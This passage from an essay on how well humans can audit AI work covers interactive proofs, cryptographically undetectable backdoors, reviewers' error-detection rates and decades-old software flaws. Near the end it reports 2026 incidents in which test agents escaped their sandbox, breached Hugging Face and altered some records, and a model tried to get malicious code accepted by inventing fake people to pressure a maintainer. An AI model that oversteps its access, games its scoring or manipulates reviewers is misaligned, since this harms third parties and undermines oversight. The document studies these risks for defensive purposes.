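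Sending work back also gives the model another try. Suppose an auditor wrongly accepts 1% of harmful submissions and lets the model resubmit without limit. If the attempts were independent, a model that made 100 harmful submissions would have a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. Real attempts aren't independent, but later ones may be more likely to succeed because the auditor gives reasons for each rejection. The same reasons that help an honest model write more clearly also help a dishonest one learn what the auditor notices. The rule therefore works better if a rejected submission also counts against the model, although this penalizes honest models whose work was merely complicated.

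The rule's biggest weakness is the word "plainly", because an auditor who goes by impression will pass harmful work that looks simple. The rule protects reliably only when it lists features that anybody can check and that rule out the harm. For example, a fixed limit on loops prevents a program from running forever. Nobody has such a list for research conclusions. The problem is even worse for large neural networks, since none of them is plainly safe, so an auditor who applied the rule strictly would reject them all.

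### How a weak verifier can check a strong prover

A checker doesn't always have to understand the work. Suppose somebody shows a colour-blind man two balls that look identical to him and claims that one is red and the other green. The man holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. The other person can always tell whether he swapped them if the colours differ, but can only guess, and will be right about half the time, if they are the same. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million, so after 20 correct answers the man can be convinced that the colours differ even though he still can't see the difference.

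In an interactive proof, a powerful prover makes a claim, and a weaker verifier asks questions that the prover can't predict. The method must be sound, meaning that no prover can get a false claim accepted except with small probability. It must also be complete, meaning that an honest prover can usually get a true claim accepted.

Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that interactive proofs exist for every question a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes. These include claims about every case, such as "no three-colouring of this map exists", and questions about which player can win a game whatever the opponent does. Proposals for debate between AI systems build on this result. But the claim has to be mathematically exact, which "this research is sound" is not. The verifier also has to carry out each step without error, which a tired human auditor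 cannot be relied on to do.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) extends the theory to a human verifier who makes mistakes. The person questions a language model about a fixed claim through a series of checks, and rejects the claim if any check fails. Each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance. If time runs out first, the person does not accept the claim.

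For the guarantee to hold, each check must come with two numbers. One is *q*, the highest probability that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly, whatever the model answers. The other is *c*, the lowest probability that the person does carry it out correctly. In the worst case a botched check always passes, so a false claim passes with probability at most:

*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

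Each pass multiplies the evidence by 1/*q̄*. To keep the risk of ever accepting a false claim below *δ*, the person accepts a claim only once the evidence reaches 1/*δ*. Zhang and colleagues prove that this works even if the model adapts its answers as it goes.

The main example is an organizer who reviews a conference schedule written by a model. The organizer lists every requirement, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once, and draws one at random in each round. If the schedule breaks any of the *J* requirements, each draw has at least a 1/*J* chance of picking a broken one. The organizer then checks the entries against the original records, so a persuasive explanation from the model doesn't affect the result.

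The strength of each check matters a great deal. The table applies these formulas to two kinds of check, with the chance of accepting a false claim limited to 5%. In the first, a false claim fails half the time, as in a well-known random test of whether two large matrices were multiplied correctly. The second is a check of a schedule with 100 requirements and a single conflict. The last column assumes that the model always gives adequate answers.

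| Chance that a correct check exposes a false claim | Chance that the person checks correctly | Passes needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 5 | 100% |
| 50% | 99% | 5 | 95% |
| 50% | 90% | 6 | 53% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 299 | 74% |
| 1% | 90% | 332 | practically 0% |

For the schedule, 299 random checks are worse than checking all 100 requirements. Interactive proofs save work only when a false claim would fail a large share of the possible checks instead of one in a hundred. Mathematicians know how to design such checks for calculations, but nobody knows how to design them for the claim that a program or a paper contains nothing harmful.

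The bound on human error is also demanding because it has to hold for every answer the model might give, including answers meant to confuse. Zhang and colleagues assume both numbers and leave them to be justified in each application. In their simulations, a second language model played the verifier. Answers accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. No people took part, so the simulations don't measure how reliably a person would carry out the checks.

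A proof that an output meets a list of requirements doesn't rule out harms that the list omits. If an organizer forgets to list wheelchair access, a schedule without it can pass every check, and the proof is still valid because it covers only the listed requirements. An auditor who doesn't know that a kind of harm exists can't put it on the list.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can give a machine learning model a backdoor that no practical test can detect.

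In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that decides whether to approve a loan based on the applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests it on past cases that the company never saw, and it performs well. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it make a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it. The company could sell this service to applicants. Ordinary tests would almost never include such an altered application by chance.

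This hidden mechanism is a backdoor. It is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from one that the company trained honestly. "Efficient" has the same meaning here as "quickly" in the definition of P. The definition comes in two strengths, depending on what the bank can see:

- A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can find it by giving the model inputs and looking at the outputs.
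- A backdoor is white-box undetectable if no efficient test can find it even with a full description of the model, including every one of its internal numbers.

The black-box theorem covers every training procedure. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on this assumption, which implies that P and NP are different. An attacker can therefore hide harmful behavior using the same kind of asymmetry that makes some solutions easy to check.

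Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues go beyond the definition by proving that, without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the honest and backdoored models differ. They also prove that the backdoor is non-replicable, which means that seeing many altered applications doesn't help an outsider alter a new one. However, the black-box guarantee doesn't protect the attacker from somebody who looks inside the model for the mechanism, which the researchers don't try to disguise.

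The white-box theorems are stronger but much narrower, applying only to two simple kinds of neural network, each with a single hidden layer whose internal numbers are largely drawn at random. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. New encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers rest on closely related problems. The other assumes that no efficient method can find a certain kind of faint pattern in noisy data. If these assumptions hold, even a bank that sees the whole network and all the training data has no efficient way to tell whether the network contains a backdoor.

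*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to any training method followed by a strong form of cryptographic code scrambling. It also adapted the approach to language models, on the further assumption that a suitable way of hiding messages in text is available.

Any efficient test that the theorem covers flags backdoored and honest models at almost the same rate, so *r* and *f* are practically equal. A bank could still discover the backdoor in other ways, for example if an employee of the company talks or an applicant gets caught.

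The result also affects attempts to certify that a model is robust, meaning that tiny changes to an input never change the model's decision. Suppose a training method always produces robust models. If that method has an undetectable backdoor, a company could deliver a model in which every input has some tiny change that would alter the decision, and no efficient test could distinguish that model from a robust one.

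### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Since detection can be impossible, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues looked at ways to neutralize a backdoor without knowing whether it is there.

One approach is for the company to prove that it followed the agreed training procedure. Cryptographers have methods for this, but producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because the white-box backdoors depend only on those. The bank could supply the numbers, or several independent servers could generate them together. This approach works when the bank knows how to train the model and is only renting computers. It is much harder to apply when the bank is also paying for the company's expertise, because then there is no agreed procedure to check against.

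Training the delivered model a little more might not break the backdoor. Any neural network has an equivalent of similar size, one layer deeper, that the standard training method leaves unchanged, and a malicious company could deliver that version. The 2022 paper left open whether the white-box backdoors can also survive further training.

The bank could also make several copies of each application, add different random noise to each copy, and average the model's answers, so that tiny changes to the input make little difference. This protects against a backdoor only if the noise is much larger than the change that activates it. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to respond to a larger change, and too much noise makes the model useless for honest applicants.

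In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) found a stronger defence for some kinds of problem. They compare it to washing hands, which removes germs whether or not anybody has seen them. The method goes back to work on faulty programs in the 1980s. Suppose a program adds numbers on a fixed-size dial, like hours on a clock, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y* safely, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results, which cancels out *u*. All three calculations are right together at least 55% of the time, so if the user repeats this many times with a new *u* each time, the most common answer is almost certainly correct, even though the user never finds out which inputs were faulty.

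Averaging over noisy copies of an input is weaker than the newer method, because an attacker who targets one applicant can corrupt the model's answers for every application close to that person's while barely changing the model's overall accuracy. The newer method queries the model at points typical of the whole population, where an accurate model has to be right most of the time.

For instance, if the correct answers are close to a linear function of the inputs, the defender can pick two random points on a line through the input being checked. The defender then extrapolates from the model's answers at those points to estimate the correct answer for the input. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of occasional bad answers. The defender needs no labelled data, and the number of questions doesn't grow with the number of input features.

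The model must be very accurate, because extending a line magnifies small errors. In the basic version, with 1,000 input features, the model's error on most inputs must be at most 1/20,000 of the error the user will tolerate. An improved version magnifies errors less if the noise in the true answers is harmless.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also prove results for polynomial functions and for a class that includes shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs. They guarantee that the cleaned answers will be accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. A defender can easily test the model's average accuracy, so the guarantee needs no unverified assumption about the model, but it does require the true answers to have one of these simple forms. The paper does not describe in general which problems the method works for, and it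 presents the results as preliminary evidence that the method could help with real models. Nothing comparable exists for a request such as "write this program", which has many good answers and no simple formula connecting them.

Whether a defender can find a backdoor also depends on how it gets into the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies attackers who add training examples whose answers, or labels, follow a hidden trigger rule. If the rule reaches the model only through those labels, the training procedure that installs the rule is also a method for learning it. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the rule. An attacker therefore can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard to learn.

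Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret key was easy to learn, the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded together as the number of examples grew. When the key was designed to be hard to learn, both stayed at chance.

This is good news about the most commonly studied attacks on language models, but it has two limits. The defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which usually come from adversarial testing or from an attack that has already happened, and the theorem doesn't help anyone notice that a backdoor exists. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who control the random numbers, edit the model's weights directly or tailor the training inputs to the rule. An untrusted model that writes a company's training code could do all three.

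### From worst cases to ordinary AI work

These impossibility results all concern the worst case. Rice's theorem shows that every general checker fails on some program, but not that it fails on many of the programs a company uses. The theorem therefore can't be used to estimate whether a company's reviewers recognize 90% of attacks or 1%. People mostly write code that they intend others to understand, and developers can require AI systems to do the same.

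The backdoor theorems are closer to a real attack, but they concern trained models delivered by an outsider, not the code, papers and datasets that make up most of an AI system's work. They prove that a capable attacker could build an undetectable backdoor, but not that any current AI system would try to, or would succeed without leaving other traces. They also give no reason to think that honest mistakes are undetectable, since no secret key protects those.

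Harmful outputs can also go undetected in work that the theorems don't cover, because a human reviewer is far weaker than the tester in those proofs. The tester can run any efficient computation, knows exactly what an honest model looks like, and never gets tired or bored. A human reviewer may have only one afternoon, and an attacker doesn't need cryptography to get code past a reviewer who wouldn't understand it.

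Christiano's view therefore seems more plausible for work where somebody can demonstrate a flaw, such as ordinary software, and Yudkowsky's for plans and conclusions that nobody can test safely. For most work in between, researchers need to measure how often auditors recognize harmful outputs, starting with how often experts find errors that the researchers already know about.

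## How often human experts miss known errors

Researchers can measure how well people recognize errors by planting some in a piece of work and asking qualified reviewers to examine it. Medical journals have run such experiments on peer reviewers since at least the 1990s. Peer reviewers do much the same job as auditors, reading finished work and advising an editor whether to accept it. Other researchers have run similar experiments on programmers who review code and radiologists who read scans.

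### Errors planted in medical papers

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, inserted eight errors into a paper that a medical journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned reports commented on an average of two errors. According to *The Peer Review Process*, nobody spotted more than five. Martyn (2011), in *Peer review*, retold the experiment as a conversation between Socrates and a journal editor. In this account, quite a lot of the reviewers found no errors, and a few wrote angry letters when they learned that the journal had tested them. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports affected how many errors they found.

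Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, ran a larger trial at the BMJ, a British medical journal. About 600 of its reviewers agreed to assess up to three papers. Each paper reported a real randomized trial (one that assigns treatments by chance), and the researchers had added nine major and five minor errors to each paper. Reviewers had three weeks per paper, were unpaid and knew that the papers were part of a study. The untrained reviewers spent a little under two hours on a paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*.

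Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. The reviewers most often caught biased randomization, a fault in how the trial assigned people to treatments.

In a third experiment, by Baxt and colleagues (1998), reviewers for an emergency-medicine journal read an invented paper with deliberate errors. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* recounts that 68% of them did not notice that the paper's results did not support its conclusions. This result is probably the most relevant to audits of AI research, because a reader who overlooks several small faults can still learn something true from a paper, while one who misses this kind of error may accept a main claim that has no support.

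### A day of training

Hardly anyone is trained to review papers, so an obvious remedy is to provide training. Schroter and colleagues gave one group of BMJ reviewers a full-day workshop and another a package to study at home. They sent out the second paper two or three months later, and the third about six months after that.

| | No training | Workshop | Home study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found in the second paper (of 9) | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
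| Major errors found in the third paper (of 9) | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |
| Reviewers who recommended rejecting the second paper | 76% | 84% | 92% |

Trained reviewers found nearly one more error in the second paper than untrained reviewers did, but still missed about two-thirds of the errors. By the third paper, the advantage was smaller and no longer statistically significant. About four in five trained reviewers had expected their reviews to improve.

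Other trials had similar results. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four of them, including the one at the BMJ, and found no effect of training on review quality, although results varied a lot between trials. Cochrane, an organization that publishes reviews of medical evidence, concluded from ten studies that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. Longer training might help more. Schroter and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews, but those reviewers may also have differed in other ways.

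### From errors found to papers rejected

Reviewers who find a third of the errors in flawed papers may still recognize more than a third of those papers as flawed, because one serious error is enough reason to reject a paper. In the BMJ trial, 76% of untrained reviewers recommended rejecting the second paper even though they found fewer than a quarter of its major errors.

But those papers contained nine major errors each, and an attacker might need only one. Suppose a reviewer has a 30% chance of finding any given error, independently of the others. The reviewer then has a 96% chance of finding at least one of nine errors, but only a 30% chance of finding a single error. If auditors recognized 30% of the attacks they reviewed, a company that audited every output would let through about two attacks on average before catching one, and a company that audited a fifth of its outputs would let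 through about 16.

The rejections are also hard to interpret because neither Godlee's trial nor Schroter's included an unaltered paper, so nobody knows the false alarm rate. If the BMJ's reviewers would have rejected 70% of sound papers, their rejecting 76% of the corrupted ones would be little evidence that they could tell the two apart. The trained reviewers may have rejected more papers partly because the course made them stricter, but that was probably not the only reason, since they also found more of the errors.

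Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some reviewers may have stopped listing a paper's errors once they had enough to justify rejecting it, in which case the counts would understate how many errors these reviewers could find. This can't explain the results for reviewers who did not reject the papers. They found fewer errors than those who did, and fewer than 40% of them noticed the biased randomization.

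### Contradictions that nobody planted

Errors that experimenters devise may be easier or harder to spot than errors that occur naturally. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* examined contradictions already present in published papers. Three scientists each read 100 trial reports, usually spending less than 40 minutes per report, with a median of 23 minutes. They counted a discrepancy only if all three and a senior scientist agreed that the report contained no viable explanation for it.

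Of the 479 discrepancies on the final list, 299 were noticed by only one of the three scientists, 78 by two, and 69 by all three. The senior scientist found the remaining 33. On average, each of the three noticed 46% of the list. The true figure is lower if all four missed any discrepancies.

Some discrepancies must also have been much easier to notice than others. If they had all been equally hard to notice, and the three scientists had been equally skilled and worked independently, we would expect all three to have noticed about 7, given how many only one or two of them noticed. All three actually noticed 69. An estimate of the remaining flaws based on the overlap between reviewers would therefore be too low.

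People who read a paper without this kind of systematic search may notice far fewer errors. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* mentions a study in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report.

### Security flaws in code

Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. The application had seven known security vulnerabilities, all of well-known types. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate.

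The developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some of the difference between good and bad reviewers may therefore have come from how readily they flagged code. A company that chose its auditors by the number of real flaws they found in such a test might select the people who flag the most, and they would also raise false alarms on ordinary code.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, tested how reviewers perform when they know there is something to find. The 146 participants, most with at least three years of professional experience, reviewed about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. The code didn't properly check input from users. In one version, this allowed a textbook attack in which a user's text becomes part of a database command. In the other, an employee could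 buy a negative number of holidays, and the company would pay them for it.

The experiment had several stages:

1. Participants reviewed the code without knowing that the study was about security.
2. The researchers told them that the code had a vulnerability, but not what kind or where, and anyone who hadn't already found it could look again.
3. The researchers revealed the flaw, explained it, and asked those who had missed it why.

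Participants found the textbook flaw much more easily than the negative number, although neither takes deep security expertise to understand. Many of those who missed the flaw at first found it after the warning. But 60 participants (41%) never found it, even though they knew it was somewhere in those 140 lines.

The participants who needed the warning knew enough to find the flaw but had not been thinking about security. This inattention is probably common in ordinary code review. Braz and colleagues cite a finding that only about 1% of review comments on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, concern possible security flaws. A company can tell its auditors to look for attacks, but it can't give them a warning that is true every time, as the one in the experiment was. If only one change in 10,000 contains an attack, auditors who hear the same warning about every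 change will soon stop taking it seriously.

### Looking straight at the problem

Drew and colleagues (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung CT scans for nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla into some of the images. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* recounts that only four of the radiologists noticed it, and none of the untrained people who did the same task. Eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked directly at it.

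Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, a failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else. Unlike the gorilla, the unexpected findings in some experiments described in *Inattentional blindness in medicine* were medically important, such as a large breast mass. The paper also reports that noticing one abnormality in an image can make radiologists less likely to notice others. Similarly, an auditor who finds an ordinary bug in a file may feel they have checked it enough and be less likely to notice other problems.

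The evidence is mixed on whether expertise helps people notice unexpected things. Skilled basketball players are more likely than novices to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through a game, and people trained in medical diagnosis do somewhat better than others on medical images. However, *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* argues that expertise can also make people more likely to miss unexpected things.

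The eye-tracking result means that a record of what an auditor opened, scrolled through or looked at is weak evidence that they checked it. An auditor could spend ten seconds on every line of a program and still miss a harmful line that they would have understood at once if a colleague had pointed to it.

### Which grades of failure the experiments measure

The gorilla and the negative holidays clearly belong to the grade of problems that an auditor sees as soon as somebody points them out. The contradictions in trial reports apparently do too, since all four scientists agreed on each one after somebody had raised it. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the list included only contradictions on which all four agreed.

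Clinicians probably missed some of the errors planted in medical papers that a statistician would have caught, and some reviewers would probably have found more with another afternoon. But time was not the only obstacle. The BMJ's reviewers spent less time on the third paper than on the first two and found slightly more errors in it. The papers differed, so this doesn't prove that extra time is useless, but it suggests that the reviewers would have missed many of the same errors on a second reading.

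None of these experiments measures how often auditors miss harm that they couldn't understand even if it were explained to them, or that nothing they can examine would reveal. The experimenters had to understand each error to count it. Schroter and colleagues deliberately avoided a gap in knowledge by choosing papers about medical records and communication, which matter in every branch of health care. This was sensible in a study of peer review, but it excluded the gap in knowledge that makes AI work hardest to audit.

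Researchers could come closer to studying errors that auditors cannot recognize by giving reviewers work from an unfamiliar field, with errors that a specialist would recognize. They could then test whether the reviewers can follow the specialist's explanation. The results would show how quickly recognition falls as the gap in knowledge grows, but they would not cover errors that no human specialist understands.

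### Audit teams and attackers

A professional audit team should do better than these volunteers on the same errors. The medical reviewers were busy, unpaid, and spent a couple of hours on each paper. An AI company could give its auditors a week, pay them well, let them run the code and examine the raw data, and have a second team repeat the work. A second reader can add a lot, since most of the discrepancies listed by the three scientists who read trial reports had been missed by at least two of them.

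The BMJ's volunteers may also have been better than average. Only about half of the reviewers whom Schroter and colleagues considered took part, and those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who continued. Some reviewers discovered that the papers were altered versions of published articles. A few said they then searched harder because they realized somebody had deliberately corrupted the text, though others had assumed that a published paper must be good.

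The experiments also put errors in everything reviewers read. An auditor who has approved a thousand harmless changes in a row has much less reason to expect a flaw in the next one and will probably look less carefully.

Journals have further protection that an audit may lack. Martyn's editor says that his journal has about 100,000 subscribers, who write in when they find mistakes in its papers. Readers can catch what two reviewers missed, but that doesn't help if the harm happens first. Peer review also relies on authors checking their own work first. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave groups of AI agents a broad topic and told them to make progress. Within weeks the agents had produced so many notes, drafts and proofs that the two researchers estimate a full review would take them months. They point out that when people can't review everything produced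 in their name, that first check is already missing. They had found no major scientific error in what they had reviewed so far. A computer had checked some of the proofs, which is strong evidence for those results. For the rest, a clean review is weaker evidence if human readers typically miss most of the errors in a paper.

An attacker would also pick the kind of error that reviewers are worst at spotting. In the holiday program, reviewers were much more likely to find one flaw than another with the same basic cause. A good audit team might therefore recognize far more than a third of the errors in these experiments but a much smaller share of the errors that a capable model would choose.

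## Exploits that rest on knowledge reviewers lack

The programmers who missed a flaw in 140 lines of holiday software already knew enough to find it. Other flaws depend on something outside the program, so a reviewer can understand every line and still miss the danger.

### Harmless lines in a dangerous program

Sometimes reviewers miss a flaw because nobody has described that kind of flaw yet. Before January 2018, a reviewer who saw that a program checked every request before looking anything up in memory would have called that part safe, because the code was correct by every rule reviewers knew. Then security researchers published Spectre, a family of attacks that can extract secrets from such programs because modern processors guess what they will have to do next. Processors had worked this way for about twenty years.

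More often, reviewers are familiar with each part of an exploit but not with the combination. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that Anthropic's model found in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The code that handles network connections lacked a check, which was normally harmless. Another step in the same code could go wrong only under a condition that seemed impossible. The missing check made that condition possible, so an outsider could use the two faults together to crash the machine. A reviewer who noticed only one of the faults would have had a decent reason to ignore it.

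The parts can also date from different years. FFmpeg, a library that many video services rely on, contained a questionable programming choice from 2003 that had no serious consequences at first. In 2010, its developers reorganized the code, which turned the old choice into a security flaw. To catch it, a reviewer of the 2010 change would have had to know about an assumption someone else had made in 2003.

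In other cases, the reviewer needs to know how the surrounding system works. Mythos Preview found a simple mistake in FreeBSD, another operating system, that let anyone on the internet take full control of certain file servers. Carlini and colleagues say that from the source code alone they might have dismissed it as impossible to exploit, because operating systems normally have protections against this kind of mistake. Those protections did not cover this part of FreeBSD, partly because its developers built the system with settings that do not appear in the faulty lines.

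### Flaws that stood for decades

Anthropic and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, have published details of several old flaws that Mythos Preview found in 2026. Mozilla gives the maintainers' account in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Anthropic reported the ages of the other three flaws.

| Software | Age of the flaw | Earlier scrutiny | What confirmed the flaw |
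|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | 27 years | Frequent audits of software of this kind | A demonstration attack |
| FreeBSD | 17 years | Carlini and colleagues give no details | An attack that took full control of a server |
| FFmpeg | 16 years | Human review and heavy automated testing | A crash that a memory-checking tool detected |
| Firefox, document conversion | 20 years | Manual inspection and automated testing | A repeatable test case |
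| Firefox, form captions | 15 years | Manual inspection and automated testing | A repeatable test case |

Much of the automated testing was fuzzing, which means running a program on millions of random inputs to see if it crashes. Researchers have written papers on how to fuzz media libraries like FFmpeg. According to Carlini and colleagues, every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed the FFmpeg flaw since 2010.

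Anthropic's researchers gave the model a program's source code on an isolated computer and asked it to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies at once, each starting from a different file, and each copy could run the program to test suspected vulnerabilities. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

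In a single Firefox release, Mozilla fixed 271 security flaws that Mythos Preview had found, and rated 180 of them high severity. Mozilla typically fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in 2025, but it fixed 423 in April 2026, including some found by people and other tools.

### How much old flaws reveal about human readers

Nobody knows how many qualified people read the lines containing the flaw that survived for 27 years, or how closely they read them, so its survival doesn't show that human reviewers can rarely spot such flaws. Carlini and colleagues suggest that people may skip important files because they assume somebody else has checked them. If everyone assumes this, a famous program with millions of users can have very few careful readers.

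Old flaws are also the ones that reviewers found hardest to spot. Suppose a program starts with 1,000 flaws, and 100 people read all of it, each with an independent 5% chance of noticing any given flaw. About six flaws would survive all 100 readers. If a later search found those six, the readers would look incompetent, although together they had found the other 994. To estimate how often reviewers recognize flaws, we need to count both the flaws they found and the flaws they missed, and the 2026 discoveries include only some of the missed ones.

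The discoveries show that wide use, a good reputation and years of testing are weak evidence that a program has no serious flaws. They also show that a model can find flaws that a program's maintainers have missed for decades. Such a model is probably better than its auditors at predicting which mistakes they tend to miss.

But they give little evidence of flaws beyond human understanding. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports Mozilla's view that an elite human researcher could have found every bug it had seen. The maintainers also understood the flaws well enough to repair them. People mostly lacked the time to search everywhere, or the idea that linked one part of the program to another.

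The search may have been biased towards familiar kinds of flaw. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on errors in how programs use memory, partly because these are easy to verify and partly because the team had experience with them. Mozilla's system discards suspected flaws that it can't reproduce. If the model had flagged an entirely new kind of flaw that caused no recognizable fault, either process might have discarded it.

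Anthropic and Mozilla treat these flaws as ordinary bugs, which are often of little use to an attacker, whereas someone who plants a flaw needs one they can exploit. An attacker could use the OpenBSD flaw to crash a machine but not to take it over. Carlini and colleagues think the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working attack. Mythos Preview also found flaws in Linux that an attacker could reach over the internet, but other defences stopped it from exploiting any of them.

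Planting a flaw also requires getting a new change accepted. Reviewers may look at a new change more closely than at code that has been there since 1998, and they know who submitted it. An attacker, though, can target what reviewers are likely to miss. The old flaws therefore show that dangerous mistakes can survive in well-known software, but not how likely a planted flaw is to pass review.

### The xz Utils backdoor

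In early 2024, somebody planted a backdoor in xz Utils, compression software that many Linux systems use. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates the two compromised releases to late February and 9 March and warns that they might let an attacker compromise remote logins. Several Linux distributions included them, though Linux Compatible notes that most of these distributions were very new or continuously updated.

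Andres Freund, who discovered the backdoor, develops database software and says he is not a security analyst, according to Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack*. Over several weeks, he had noticed that remote logins to his test systems were using a lot of processor time and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. Freund (2024) explained in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, a message to a security mailing list on 29 March, that he first suspected the copy distributed with Debian, a version of Linux, but then found that the compromise was in the original project.

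Freund thought the person who had submitted the code was probably involved. Somebody might instead have taken over that person's computer, but this seemed less likely because the person had also discussed supposed fixes on several mailing lists. In a reply to Freund, Delalande (2024) hoped that recent changes to a separate project, the Linux kernel, would get extra scrutiny because the same person had been involved in them.

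The backdoor got through because nobody who could have stopped the releases recognized it, including the people who packaged them for Linux distributions. It is less clear how many of them read the code. Freund also found that one portion of the backdoor was only in the packages that users download, so someone who carefully read the project's public code would not have seen all of it. The case is therefore better evidence of how projects review code in practice than of what an expert would recognize with access to all the code.

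The discovery also depended on luck. Freund investigated because the backdoor slowed down his logins and he was curious about the cause. No symptom of the OpenBSD flaw led anyone to it in 27 years. If the xz backdoor had been as hard to notice, it might have reached far more computers before anyone found it.

### AI agents on real systems in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing compromised parts of the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to solve security exercises in an isolated environment. OpenAI says they reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a service that supplied them with software packages.

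The incident shows that AI systems can find and use flaws that a product's developers don't know about. Willison (2026) reports that the package service's release notes credited OpenAI with eight newly catalogued vulnerabilities. The incident doesn't measure how well people recognize planted exploits, because these agents used existing flaws and did not have to get harmful code past a reviewer.

Investigators could reconstruct much of what happened. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later account, which covers about 17,600 actions over more than four days. The company recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside computer the agents had taken over, and compared them with its own records.

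For its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, which tests AI models, had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR acknowledges that this data missed a small part of the activity. The material was also so extensive that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The agents under investigation had altered parts of some records, though METR found only small-scale changes.

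The agents' motives were harder to establish. Hugging Face believed they had broken in to steal the solutions to their exercises, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the automated scoring worked, even though the two organizations could agree on many of the agents' actions.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes the company's own findings as several missed signals and failures to act. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and some agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to trace suspicious activity to one of the tests, but they advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents then used the package service so heavily that it failed on 4 July. Staff discovered that somebody had gained administrator control of the service only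 when they investigated the failure. OpenAI fixed the problems it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents began exploiting another flaw.

The staff could see the activity but didn't understand what it meant. In early July, the incident response leaders still didn't understand why the message board mattered. An expert could probably have explained it to them in a few sentences, so this was closer to a failure to connect known facts than to a harm they couldn't have understood.

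The same month, an agent tried to get a human reviewer to approve malicious code. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on simulated networks and had deliberately given them internet access. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, identifies 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code for a real open-source project and created fake people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer recognized the code as malicious and refused.

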